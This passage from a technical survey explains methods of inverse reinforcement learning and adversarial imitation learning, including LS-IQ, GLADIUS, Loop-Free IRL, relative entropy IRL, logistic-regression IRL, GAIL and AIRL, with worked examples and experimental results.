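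IQ-Learn's penalty has another gap. It covers only the expert's data, so if an action never appears there, the likelihood keeps rising as the action's Q falls, and nothing stops the implied reward from falling too. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, instead analysed a squared penalty averaged over an equal mixture of expert and learner data. If the penalty has weight c, the best reward against a fixed learner is

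r(s,a) = (ρ_E − ρ_L) / (c(ρ_E + ρ_L))

where ρ_E and ρ_L are the occupancies of the expert and the learner at that state and action. This reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c, which makes training more stable. LS-IQ also corrects the treatment of absorbing states, which the agent can never leave, and improved imitation most in tasks that have them. The formula is less encouraging for anyone who wants to measure preferences, because the reward shrinks towards zero as the learner comes to match the expert.

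### Why one next state is not enough

Random transitions cause a separate problem because a dataset with continuous states usually contains only one next state for each recorded state and action. That next state gives an unbiased estimate of r_Q, but squaring the estimate gives a biased estimate of r_Q².

Add a third state, C, to the two-state world, with an action that leads to A or B with equal odds. The next state is worth 3.219 or 1.386, or 2.303 on average. With γ = 0.5, the true Q of this action is its reward plus 1.151. A single transition suggests either the reward plus 1.609 or the reward plus 0.693, so it is off by 0.458 in one direction or the other. These errors average to zero, but the square of each is 0.21. The squared one-sample error therefore averages 0.21 even at the true Q, where the Bellman error is zero. In general, as Kang shows,

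average squared one-sample error = (Bellman error)² + γ² Var(V(s'))

More data does not remove the variance term. Because this term depends on Q, minimising the total error brings the estimated values of A and B too close together. Suppose the anchor action is to stay in states A and B and to take the random action in state C, the three states appear equally often in the data, and the action probabilities are already correct. Minimising the squared one-sample error then gives V(A) = 2.91 and V(B) = 1.69 instead of the correct 3.22 and 1.39. The implied reward for switching in B is −0.46, half its true size.

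Researchers call this the double-sampling problem because a second, independent next state from the same state and action would solve it. Multiplying the errors from the two next states, instead of squaring one error, gives an unbiased estimate. Recorded data rarely include a second next state for the same state and action. IQ-Learn's squared penalty has the same bias if it uses one next state at a time, much as RCAL's absolute penalty does.

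GenPQR avoids the bias by holding its targets fixed during each regression, so the regression learns their average. But Kang and colleagues point out that repeating these regressions can diverge when Q is not a table, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They therefore minimise the Bellman error directly and correct the bias.

### GLADIUS

Their method, GLADIUS, assumes a softmax expert and an anchor action with a known reward g(s). Ignoring the sampling problem for a moment, its loss for a recorded state and action is

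−log π(a|s) + 1[a is the anchor] · (g(s) + γ E[V(s')] − Q(s,a))²

where the indicator 1[…] is 1 for the anchor and 0 for other actions. As in DeepPQR, the expert's choices determine the differences between action values and the anchor determines their level, but GLADIUS fits both at once. The Bellman error covers only the anchor because the other rewards are unknown. Unlike IQ-Learn's likelihood and penalty, these two terms do not compete. With unlimited data and a flexible enough Q, the true Q minimises both.

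To correct the bias, GLADIUS trains a second function, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s') from the current state and action. It then replaces the squared Bellman error with

(g(s) + γV(s') − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))²

When we expand the squares, the terms in V(s')² cancel, leaving an expression that is linear in V(s'). A single next state therefore gives an unbiased estimate. For the random action in C, the ideal ζ is 2.303. The subtracted term is then 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21, which removes the bias exactly.

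An inaccurate ζ makes the subtracted term too large, so the loss underestimates the Bellman error. The algorithm therefore keeps updating ζ as Q changes.

1. Hold Q fixed and take a gradient step on ζ that reduces the average of (V(s') − ζ(s,a))² over a batch of transitions.
2. Hold ζ fixed and take a gradient step on Q that reduces the likelihood loss plus the corrected anchor error.
3. After many rounds of steps 1 and 2, return r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a).

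Step 1 uses transitions for every action, not just the anchor action, because step 3 needs the expected next value for each one. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and step 2 can use the ordinary squared error without ζ. The alternation resembles adversarial training, except that ζ is fitted by ordinary regression and no learner acts in the environment.

### What the convergence guarantee assumes

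The loss is not convex in the weights of a neural network, so gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. Kang and colleagues rule this out by showing that the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least some constant times the gap between the current loss and its minimum. The gradient can therefore be zero only at a global minimum. A sum of two functions that satisfy the condition need not satisfy it, but this loss does because the likelihood term controls the differences between action values within a state and the anchor term controls their level.

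The proof assumes that the function class contains the true Q. It also assumes that, throughout training, small changes in the weights can move the outputs at all the evaluated data points independently. A linear model meets this second condition only if it has at least as many features as there are distinct points, and a neural network meets it if it is wide enough and its weights stay close enough to their starting values.

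This requirement is demanding. Kang and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of ten units. In their largest tests, which added 100 irrelevant variables to the state, the data contained tens of thousands of distinct states, far more than the number of weights in the network. GLADIUS still estimated rewards with an average error of about 11 per cent, but the theorem does not explain this success.

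Under the assumptions, and with suitable step sizes, the root mean square error of Q has a statistical part that shrinks as N^(−1/2), where N is the number of transitions, and an optimisation part that shrinks as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of gradient steps. The statistical rate is faster than the rates that Belomestny and colleagues proved for policies of unknown form, because it relies on the assumption that the function class contains the true Q.

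The error is an average over the expert's behaviour, so it can be small even when the errors in rare situations are large. In the bus simulation, each period of maintenance costs 1 per unit of mileage, replacing the engine costs 5, and γ is 0.95. The expert usually replaces the engine early, so maintenance at high mileage is rare.

| Mileage | True reward for maintenance | Estimate, 50 trajectories | Times in test data | Estimate, 1,000 trajectories | Times in test data |
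|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.07 | 412 | −1.00 | 7,994 |
| 5 | −5 | −4.88 | 8 | −4.97 | 274 |
| 7 | −7 | −8.41 | 1 | −6.77 | 8 |
| 10 | −10 | −13.68 | 0 | −9.36 | 0 |

At mileage 10, the network extrapolates the estimate. An analyst predicting how the operator would respond to a ban on early replacement would depend on estimates like this one.

GLADIUS estimates the reward without a transition model. An analyst can also predict the response to a changed reward, such as a subsidy, by running an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the same transitions. But predicting the response to new transition probabilities still requires a model of them, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

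### Continuous actions and the gradient of Q

GLADIUS computes V by summing over a finite set of actions. A robot arm chooses from a continuum of movements, so there is no list of actions to classify, and the sum becomes an integral that is hard to compute. Differentiating the softmax formula with respect to the action avoids the integral. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and V does not depend on the action,

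∇_a log π(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a)

The left-hand side, called the score, points towards actions that the expert is more likely to choose. A diffusion policy can estimate the score. During training, the algorithm adds noise to the expert's actions, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy action and the state. Dividing the predicted noise by the standard deviation of the noise and reversing the sign gives the score of the noisy actions.

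Suppose the expert's action in some state follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 0.2. The score is −(a − m)/0.04, so Q must be −(a − m)²/0.08 plus a constant. The score doesn't determine this constant, which may differ between states.

The estimate is exact only as the noise approaches zero. In this example, noise with variance 0.01 widens the distribution and reduces the slope of the score from 25 to about 20, which makes Q look flatter than it is. In the smallest maze in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, an agent trained on the recovered reward also did worse as the noise increased. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time with the lowest noise setting, 87 per cent with four times as much noise and 68 per cent with eight times as much.

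### The three stages of Loop-Free IRL

The Loop-Free method builds a reward from this score in three stages and freezes the output of each before starting the next. It models the expert as departing from a baseline policy, which gives the probabilities with which the expert would choose actions if they all had equal value. The entropy bonus is relative to this baseline, and the simplest choice is a uniform one. Besides demonstrations, the method needs a fixed dataset collected with the baseline policy.

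The Q network is trained so that its gradient with respect to the action matches the expert's score minus the baseline's score. A second loss trains it to give the expert's action a higher Q than slightly altered versions of that action, by a margin of 1. A separate network for V then minimises the average of exp(Q − V) − (Q − V) − 1 over baseline actions. The derivative of this loss with respect to V is zero when exp(Q − V) averages to 1, which is the definition of V relative to the baseline. The method therefore learns V without computing the integral directly.

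The margin is hard to justify under the softmax model, in which the expert sometimes picks a slightly worse action. The margin also needs careful tuning. In the smallest maze, success fell from 98 per cent to 57 per cent with a margin of 0.5 and to 61 per cent with a margin of 2. An analyst who has only demonstrations cannot observe success rates and would have to choose the margin some other way.

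Matching gradients leaves an unknown offset b(s) in the values of each state. The second stage trains a network to estimate b(s) and adds the estimate to both Q and V. In an absorbing state, such as the end of a game, the reward is zero forever, so the method pushes Q + b towards zero there. A target of zero is consistent with the method's relative entropy bonus, which is zero for an agent that acts like the baseline. Under the ordinary entropy bonus, an absorbing state with two actions and no reward would still have a value of ln 2/(1−γ).

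Absorbing states set the level only at the end of an episode. Shaping with any Φ that is zero in those states leaves both the policy and the end values unchanged, so the offset elsewhere has to come from another condition. The method minimises the squared reward implied by each transition,

(Q(s,a) + b(s) − γ(V(s') + b(s')))²

plus a small penalty on b(s) itself. The choice of reward thus again rests largely on a preference for small rewards, as in IQ-Learn. But Q and V stay frozen while b(s) changes, so this penalty cannot distort the estimated policy. The loss uses one next state at a time, and in environments with random transitions it therefore has the double-sampling bias. Removing b(s) made the results worse in the tasks the researchers tested, which shows that the correction helps but not that it finds the right offset.

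To obtain the reward, the method re-estimates V from the corrected Q, then uses both datasets to train a final network to predict Q(s,a) − γV(s') from the state and action. This regression averages over next states, like the last step of CSI. The researchers limit extreme targets to stabilise training, which also limits how large the learned rewards can be.

The rewards had a higher average correlation with the true rewards than those of eight other methods. It is less clear how far the level can be trusted, because the proof that the unknown offset depends only on the state holds only within a connected region of actions where the score is reliable. An expert who passes an obstacle on the left or the right, but never drives straight at it, produces two separate regions. The score describes the best line on each side but gives little information about which side the expert prefers.

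Demonstrations alone also don't distinguish the effect of the baseline policy from that of the reward. If an expert often turns left, left turns may be rewarding, or they may be common under the baseline. On a simulated hopping robot, an agent trained on the recovered reward earned 3,868 points when the method assumed a particular normal distribution as the baseline and 3,414 when it assumed a uniform one. On a simulated swimmer, the uniform baseline did better, with 285 points against 208.

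Errors in each stage carry over to the later ones. When the researchers replaced the diffusion model with flow matching, another way to learn a distribution by transforming noise, the recovered rewards were generally worse after the same number of training passes. They suggest that the less accurate score caused this. Results also got worse with only a half or a quarter of the demonstrations, because the first stage learns the shape of Q only near recorded expert actions.

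Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) compare diffusion models to extract a relative reward for whole trajectories, so their result depends on which behaviours the models represent. Loop-Free IRL needs only one diffusion model and gives a reward for each state and action, but it has to assume the missing level of Q.

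## Telling expert data from data of a fixed baseline policy

Loop-Free IRL needs data from a baseline policy mainly to compute state values. Two older methods depend on such data more heavily because they learn the reward from how the expert's behaviour differs from the baseline's. The baseline may be a random policy or an existing controller, and it stays fixed during learning.

### From a classifier to a density ratio

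Suppose that we mix n_E samples from the expert with n_B samples from the baseline. A sample x can be a state, a transition or a whole trajectory, and p_E(x) and p_B(x) are its probabilities under the two sources. Among samples equal to x, the expected share that came from the expert is

D(x) = n_E p_E(x) / (n_E p_E(x) + n_B p_B(x))

An ideal discriminator outputs this share as its probability. Dividing D by 1 − D cancels the denominator, and taking logs gives

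ln [D(x)/(1 − D(x))] = ln [p_E(x)/p_B(x)] + ln (n_E/n_B)

With equal sample sizes the last term is zero, so the log-odds equal the log density ratio. We get the ratio without estimating either density, which is hard when x has many variables.

In the earlier comparison between the expert and a coin-tossing agent in state A, the discriminator outputs 0.615 for a switch, which corresponds to log-odds of ln 1.6 = 0.47. If the baseline supplies ten times as many samples as the expert, the output falls to 0.138 and the log-odds to −1.83. Adding ln(n_B/n_E) = ln 10 = 2.30 restores the log-odds to 0.47. According to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), an analyst can therefore over-sample or under-sample either source during training without changing the corrected ratio. A loss that averages over each dataset separately needs no correction, because it gives the two sources equal weight.

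### Reweighting baseline trajectories

Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared whole trajectories. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and looked for a distribution P over trajectories that matches the expert's discounted feature totals within a small tolerance. Among all such distributions, they chose the one closest to the baseline's distribution Q. They measured closeness by relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(P/Q) under P. The solution is

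P(τ) = Q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the discounted reward of trajectory τ and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives ln [P(τ)/Q(τ)] = R(τ) − ln Z, so a trajectory's log density ratio is its total reward minus a constant. Boularias and colleagues did not train a discriminator. They fitted this ratio by adjusting the reward weights as follows.

1. Record trajectories under the baseline policy and compute the feature totals of each one.
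2. Weight each trajectory by exp(R(τ)) under the current reward, and scale the weights to add up to one.
3. Subtract the weighted average of the feature totals from the demonstrations' average, and move the reward weights in the direction of the difference, with a small adjustment for the tolerance.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward settles.

Relative entropy IRL reuses the same trajectories for every trial reward and changes only their weights, so it has no inner loop. The transition probabilities appear in both P and Q, so they cancel. If a policy other than the baseline generated the trajectories, then for each action in a trajectory, step 2 must also multiply that trajectory's weight by the baseline's probability of the action divided by the other policy's probability of it.

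When transitions are random, P may describe behaviour that no policy could produce. If an action leads by chance to either a good or a bad state, the factor exp(R(τ)) makes the good state more likely, as if the expert could control which one occurs. With a uniform baseline, P has the maximum-entropy form that Cao and colleagues criticised.

Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL with ten demonstrations per task and trajectories from a uniformly random policy. On a simulated racetrack with 5,100 states and three reward features, it learned a reward close to the expert's. A model-based maximum-entropy method did equally well, but the researchers had specified which next states were possible. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, relative entropy IRL needed only ten random trajectories of 100 steps. The model-based method missed the high reward at the goal because its learned model was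 inaccurate. The researchers used the true transition probabilities to turn the learned rewards into policies, so the comparison depends only on the quality of the rewards. In a third task, tossing a ball on a string into a cup, the reward had 290 features and the learned policy succeeded every time after 1,000 sampled trajectories.

### Why long trajectories defeat the weights

The weights are exponentials of total rewards. A trajectory whose total reward is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so one or two trajectories can dominate the average in step 3.

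Suppose an agent chooses between the same two actions at each of H steps. The expert takes the first action with probability 0.8, and the baseline takes it with probability 0.5. Each step then multiplies a trajectory's weight by 1.6 or 0.4. The weights average 1 under the baseline, but their squares average 1.36^H. For estimating an average, n baseline trajectories are therefore only about as useful as n/1.36^H trajectories drawn from the expert's distribution. With ten steps, 1,000 baseline trajectories are equivalent to about 46 expert trajectories, and with 40 steps, about 220,000 are equivalent to one.

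Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, tested relative entropy IRL on a real robot arm with a neural network as the reward. Their baseline samples came from a controller fitted to the 25 to 30 human demonstrations rather than from a random policy. The robot still never placed a dish in a rack, and it poured almonds into a cup in only 10 per cent of attempts. In their simulations, more samples generally did not help the methods with a fixed sampling distribution, because the new samples came from the same regions as the old ones.

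Relative entropy IRL also performed poorly in a driving simulation. In *Density Matching Reward Learning*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2016) learned rewards for three driving styles from 30 demonstrations of each. Cars that followed the rewards from relative entropy IRL collided in 47.5 to 60 per cent of runs, compared with 12.5 to 40 per cent for a model-based maximum-entropy method. The researchers' own method, which needs no baseline and gives high rewards to states and actions that resemble the expert's, had no collisions. The experiment did not separate the effect of uneven weights from other causes, such as the restriction to linear rewards.

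### Logistic-regression IRL

Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, compared single transitions, which avoids multiplying ratios over a whole trajectory. The method assumes that the expert chooses the probabilities π(s'|s) of its next state directly. At each step the expert receives a reward r(s) and pays a cost for departing from the baseline's probabilities b(s'|s). The cost is the KL divergence between the two, so the state value satisfies

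V(s) = r(s) + max_π {γ E_π[V(s')] − KL(π‖b)}

The best choice multiplies the baseline probability of each next state by exp(γV(s')) and rescales the results to add up to one. Substituting it into the equation for V gives

ln [π(s'|s)/b(s'|s)] = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

If the cost has a weight other than one, the method recovers r and V only up to that scale, as with an unknown temperature.

This model matches the softmax model, apart from a constant in the reward, when the reward depends only on the state, each action leads with certainty to a different state, and the baseline picks actions uniformly. When transitions are random, the model assumes more control than a real expert has. But the data need not include actions, so the method can use recordings of human movement without force measurements.

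The ratio in this equation is conditional on the current state, but the expert and the baseline may also visit different states. Uchibe therefore trained two classifiers.

1. Train a state classifier to tell expert states from baseline states. Its log-odds f(s) estimate how much likelier the expert is to be in s.
2. Train a transition classifier on pairs (s, s') and force its log-odds to have the form f(s) + r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Keep f fixed and adjust only r and V, each of which is a neural network.
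3. Return r as the reward and V as the state value.

If the datasets differ in size, the same correction enters both classifiers and cancels.

A variant of the two-state world illustrates the split. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the expert moves to B with probability 0.8 from either state, while the baseline moves to A or B with equal probability. After we subtract f(s), the log-odds are ln 1.6 = 0.47 for a move to B and ln 0.4 = −0.92 for a move to A. They differ by 1.386, and only the term γV(s') depends on the destination, so V(B) exceeds V(A) by 1.386/0.5 = 2.77. The log-odds do not depend on the starting state, so r(s) − V(s) is the same in both states, and the reward in B is also 2.77 higher than in A.

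The expert spends 80 per cent of its time in B and the baseline spends 50 per cent, so the state classifier's output f is 1.386 higher for B than for A. Without f, the reward network would absorb this difference and wrongly rate B 4.16 higher than A.

A state-only reward and a known baseline remove most of the ambiguity that reward shaping normally leaves. *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, a patent for an earlier version of the method, notes that the reward is still determined only up to a constant. Adding c to every reward raises every state value by c/(1−γ) and leaves the ratio unchanged. The data also don't determine the discount factor. If we assume γ' instead of γ, multiplying V by γ/γ' and adjusting r(s) to compensate keeps the classifier's output the same. In the example, assuming γ = 0.9 would give a reward difference of 1.54 instead of 2.77.

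### What the experiments measured

The earlier version estimated the density ratio first and then fitted r and V to it by least squares. In a test on a simulated pendulum with known costs, using 300 transitions from each source, four ways of estimating the ratio all gave more accurate costs than two versions of an older method that fits the value function by maximum likelihood. Logistic regression had the smallest error, though two of the other estimators were not significantly worse. Cross-validation also selected the true discount factor, about 0.94. Since any discount factor can produce the same ratio, the correct choice must have come from the penalties and the limited set of functions used for r and V, and we cannot count on it elsewhere.

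The inventors also recorded seven people trying to balance a pole, 73 cm long in one condition and 29 cm in the other. Two never managed it, and the inventors analysed the other five. For one of the five, the cost learned with the long pole gave the best predictions of new data with both poles. This is modest evidence that a learned cost can carry over to changed dynamics.

Uchibe then applied the neural network version to six Atari games, using 1.5 million frames of play from three people. A random player loses too early to produce a useful baseline, so Uchibe took one random action from every state the people had reached. Both datasets therefore had the same states, which made the state classifier unnecessary. This procedure also required a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, so the experiment was not offline.

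Agents trained on the learned reward scored lower than agents trained on the real game score. With the learned V as a starting point, they slightly outscored the human players on Enduro and Seaquest. Combining the real score with the learned V gave the best results in all six games. A method that compares the exponentiated rewards of whole trajectories, much as relative entropy IRL does, performed extremely badly. Uchibe suggests that the total rewards of long trajectories of different lengths varied too much.

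Uchibe timed three ways of learning the reward in the board game Reversi. The expert data were 100,000 transitions by the winners of games between three fixed players, and the baseline data were 100,000 transitions from games between random players.

| Method | Hours to learn the reward |
|---|---|
| Comparison of whole trajectories | 1.7 |
| Logistic-regression IRL | 4.5 |
| Model-based deep maximum-entropy IRL, with an inner loop | 38.5 |

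Agents trained on the logistic-regression reward and those trained on the model-based reward won about equally often, and those trained on the trajectory method's reward did slightly worse. The best agents used the logistic-regression reward and started from the learned V. They learned faster than agents rewarded only for winning, probably because the learned reward gives feedback on every move. In both game experiments the method's output sped up learning, but only the pendulum test compared the learned function with the true one.

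### When the datasets barely overlap

The log density ratio is finite only where both sources produce data. If a discriminator classifies every expert and baseline sample correctly, doubling its log-odds always lowers the logistic loss, so training pushes their magnitude towards infinity. In practice, a penalty on the weights or the point at which training stops then determines how large the log-odds and the reward become, so very high accuracy is a warning sign.

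Separation can occur even when the true ratio is finite everywhere. Suppose a single measurement follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 4 for the expert and −4 for the baseline. The true log density ratio at x is 8x. If we draw 1,000 samples from each source, there is a 94 per cent chance that every expert sample is positive and every baseline sample negative. Log-odds of 20x then fit the data better than the correct 8x. For means of m and −m, *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows that the number of samples needed to avoid such solutions grows exponentially with m².

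In the experiments in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), estimating a ratio by classification typically worked when the KL divergence between the sources was below about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which suggests a rough limit. The two normal distributions above are 32 nats apart. In the example with two actions and probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, each step adds 0.19 nats, so whole trajectories pass 20 nats after about 104 steps. The divergence between the action choices in a single transition stays at 0.19 nats, which favours Uchibe's approach. But the expert and the baseline may visit very different states, and then the state classifier has the same problem.

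Relative entropy IRL can fail in a similar way. If no baseline trajectory resembles a demonstration, the algorithm can keep raising the demonstration's reward without affecting the weighted average that should constrain it. Finn and colleagues found that their similar objective often grew without limit when they trained on small batches. They prevented this by adding the demonstrations to the background samples, but then had to estimate how likely each demonstration was under the expert's unknown policy.

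### A reward relative to the baseline

Even with plenty of overlap, the reward depends on the baseline, as it does in Loop-Free IRL. In the next table, the expert still moves to B with probability 0.8, and only the baseline changes.

| Baseline's probability of moving to B | Learned reward in B minus reward in A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 |
| 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.62 |

The expert's behaviour is identical in every row, yet the learned preference for B disappears and then reverses. Each learned reward is correct if the baseline matches what the expert would do without any reward. An analyst who picks a dataset for convenience has no reason to assume that it does. For example, a company's old controller may already serve most of the expert's goals, and the learned reward would then omit those goals. Uchibe calls the dependence on the baseline dataset a major limitation.

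When there are no baseline data, the patent replaces b(s'|s) with a uniform distribution. The method then attributes to the reward whatever the environment does by itself. For example, a tilted pole falls by itself, but with a uniform baseline the method treats the fall as the expert's choice.

### Remedies and their costs

Starting the baseline from the expert's states, as in the Atari experiment, removes differences between the states that the expert and the baseline visit. This requires a simulator or a resettable system, and it concentrates the data around the expert's path, so the reward elsewhere depends on how the networks generalise.

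*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* introduces intermediate distributions between the two sources, trains a classifier for each neighbouring pair and adds up their log-odds. For the normal distributions with means of −4 and 4, intermediate means of −2, 0 and 2 replace one gap of 32 nats with four gaps of 2. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) points out that the method needs only samples from the intermediate distributions. However, each classifier must give accurate log-odds for data from the original sources, which it may not have trained on, because it trains only on two neighbouring distributions. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) avoids this mismatch by training a single classifier on both sources and several overlapping distributions at once. In *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024), telescoping still failed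 on images more complicated than handwritten digits. For behaviour, the intermediate samples should also be transitions that could occur, and collecting those may require running new policies.

*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* instead maps the data into a feature space before classifying them. An invertible map preserves both the density ratio and the KL divergence, so its only possible benefit is to make the ratio easier to learn. A map that discards information can make distributions overlap that previously did not, but the ratio is then the same for samples that differ only in the discarded information. The reward will therefore not reflect any discarded detail that mattered to the expert.

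Finn and colleagues replaced the fixed sampling policy with one that they kept improving under the current reward, so that new samples came from regions where the reward was high. Using policies trained together with the reward, the robot placed the dish in every attempt and poured successfully in 84.7 per cent. A new pouring policy trained on the finished reward succeeded only 34 per cent of the time, so the reward was accurate only near the trajectories it had been trained on. The approach also requires policy optimisation and interaction with the environment, which a fixed baseline avoids. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (Uchibe and Doya, 2020) makes a similar change to logistic-regression IRL by replacing the baseline with the learner's policy.

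## Telling expert data from the learner's own behaviour

Replacing the fixed baseline with the learner's current policy turns reward learning into a cycle. A classifier learns to tell the expert's data from the learner's, and the learner adjusts its policy so that the classifier scores its behaviour as more like the expert's. The classifier then trains again on the new behaviour. The scheme comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

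Adversarial methods still optimise a policy, and interleave this with reward learning, one small policy step at a time. They are model-free but not offline, because the learner has to keep acting in the environment. In return, the comparison data move towards the expert's as training proceeds, which eases the problem of datasets that barely overlap.

### Imitation as occupancy matching

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) derives GAIL, the best-known adversarial method, from inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers often judged rewards by the policies they led to, so Ho and Ermon asked why anyone who wants a policy should learn a reward first.

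Their derivation compares the occupancy ρ_π of a policy π with the expert's occupancy ρ_E. The expected discounted reward of π is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reward that favours the expert most over its strongest rival:

max_r min_π Σ (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) r(s,a) − H(π) − ψ(r)

H(π) is the discounted entropy of the policy, and ψ is a penalty on rewards. Ho and Ermon proved that the maximum and minimum can swap places, so we can fix a policy first and then find the maximising reward. This gives a number that measures how far ρ_π is from ρ_E, and the learner minimises this distance minus H(π). Learning a reward and then optimising it therefore amounts to matching the expert's occupancy.

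The penalty ψ determines how the method measures the distance between the expert's and the learner's occupancies. With no penalty, the reward can grow without limit wherever the occupancies differ, so they have to match exactly. This is impractical in a large environment, because a finite dataset misses most states and actions, so the expert's measured occupancy there is zero and the learner would have to avoid them all. Limiting rewards to weighted sums of chosen features, with a cap on the weights, gives the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng. This works with large neural policies, but the learner may fail to copy behaviour that the features do not capture.

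GAIL's penalty makes the distance equal to the best score that a discriminator D(s,a) can achieve at telling the two sources apart:

max_D E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_learner[log(1 − D(s,a))]

When the occupancies are scaled to sum to one, this equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, minus log 4. The divergence is zero only when the two occupancies are identical. GAIL approximates the solution with two neural networks.

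1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Take a gradient step that improves the discriminator on the expert's data and the new data.
3. Take a policy step that raises the expected sum of −log(1 − D), using a method called TRPO that limits how far the policy can change at once.
4. Repeat from step 1.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks with small sets of demonstrations, each about 50 steps long. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, it matched the expert with every dataset size, while behaviour cloning never got above 60 per cent. On a simple reaching task, behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Training GAIL took about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts on the true rewards.

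### Why success erases the reward

Like the classifiers that use a fixed baseline, GAIL's discriminator estimates a density ratio, so its ideal log-odds are ln [ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a)]. When the learner matches the expert, these log-odds are zero and the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The reward in step 3 is then always ln 2, so a new agent trained on it would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

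Stopping earlier does not help much, because the log-odds still depend on the learner's behaviour even though the expert's preferences stay the same. In state A of the two-state world, the expert switches with probability 0.8. If the learner and the expert visit A equally often, the log-odds for switching are 0.47 when the learner switches with probability 0.5, 0 when it switches with probability 0.8, and −0.12 when it switches with probability 0.9.

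An entropy bonus with weight λ leaves some information in the discriminator, because it keeps the learner slightly more random than the expert. At the exact solution, the learner's policy is a softmax policy with temperature λ for the discriminator's reward, so differences in that reward are proportional to λ. Ho and Ermon used a bonus only on the reaching task, where a weight of 0.001 worked well. At that weight, the differences would be a thousandth of their size in the ordinary softmax model, too small to measure reliably with a neural network.

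An analyst also cannot fit an action-value function to the matched behaviour and calculate the reward from it. Kang shows that matching occupancies constrains only one weighted average of the errors in the Bellman equation. Positive errors in some states can cancel negative errors in others, so the equation may not hold in any state even though the average is right.

### Building the learner's policy into the classifier

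Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward survives. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a model that makes the probability of an expert trajectory proportional to

p(s₀) Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) exp f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})

where the product runs over all steps and f is a score to be learned. The learner produces the same trajectory with probability p(s₀) Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) π(a_t|s_t). In the ratio of the two, the starting probability and the transition probabilities cancel, so the log density ratio is

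Σ [f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) − log π(a_t|s_t)] + constant

An earlier proposal used these log-odds in a discriminator for whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, it failed on all but the simplest of four tasks, because the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy little to learn from. They therefore kept the contribution of a single transition:

D(s,a,s') = exp f(s,a,s') / (exp f(s,a,s') + π(a|s))

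The log-odds of this discriminator are f − log π. This form is useful because improving the discriminator changes f in the same direction as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning would, provided the learner's policy is optimal for the current f. It also means that a learner using the log-odds as its reward maximises the sum of f and its policy's entropy. Kang points out that the discriminator is not the true classifier for a single transition, which would have to account for every time and history that could lead to that transition.

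The learner's action probabilities are known, so the network only has to learn f. At the ideal solution, the learner acts like the expert and D is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But D can equal 0.5 only if exp f equals π, which is now the expert's policy, so

f(s,a,s') = log π_E(a|s)

The score therefore remains informative after the discriminator can no longer tell the sources apart. However, it is only the log-policy reward, which behaviour cloning estimates without any interaction. Fu and colleagues recognised that this reward mostly encourages an agent to copy the expert's old actions. To get a reward that holds up in a new environment, they split the score into two parts:

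f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The function g is the candidate reward, and the other two terms are shaping with Φ = −h. Ideally, h will account for the value of future states, leaving only immediate reward in g.

### When the split recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant in some environments, and Kang sets out more exactly what the proof needs:

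1. The expert's reward depends only on the state.
2. Transitions are deterministic.
3. The states are sufficiently linked. Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states. Every state must also occur in the data both as a current state and as a next state.
4. Training converges exactly, so that f = log π_E for every possible transition.

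Under the first two conditions, log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). By the fourth, this equals g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). Let Δ = h − V and δ = g − r. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0

for every possible transition. If s can lead to x or to y, the first two terms are the same in both cases, so Δ(x) = Δ(y). Following the links from state to state, we find that Δ equals the same number c everywhere. The equation then gives δ(s) = (1−γ)c. So h is the state value plus a constant, and g is the true reward plus a constant, which does not affect behaviour.

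AIRL would therefore recover the true reward of the expert from the previous section, which moves to B with probability 0.8 from either state. The same calculation applies with g and h in place of r and V, so g and h are both 2.77 higher in B than in A.

### What happens without each condition

**A reward that depends on actions.** No state-only reward fits the expert in the original two-state world, because its choices in A require h(B) to be higher than h(A), while its choices in B require them to be equal.

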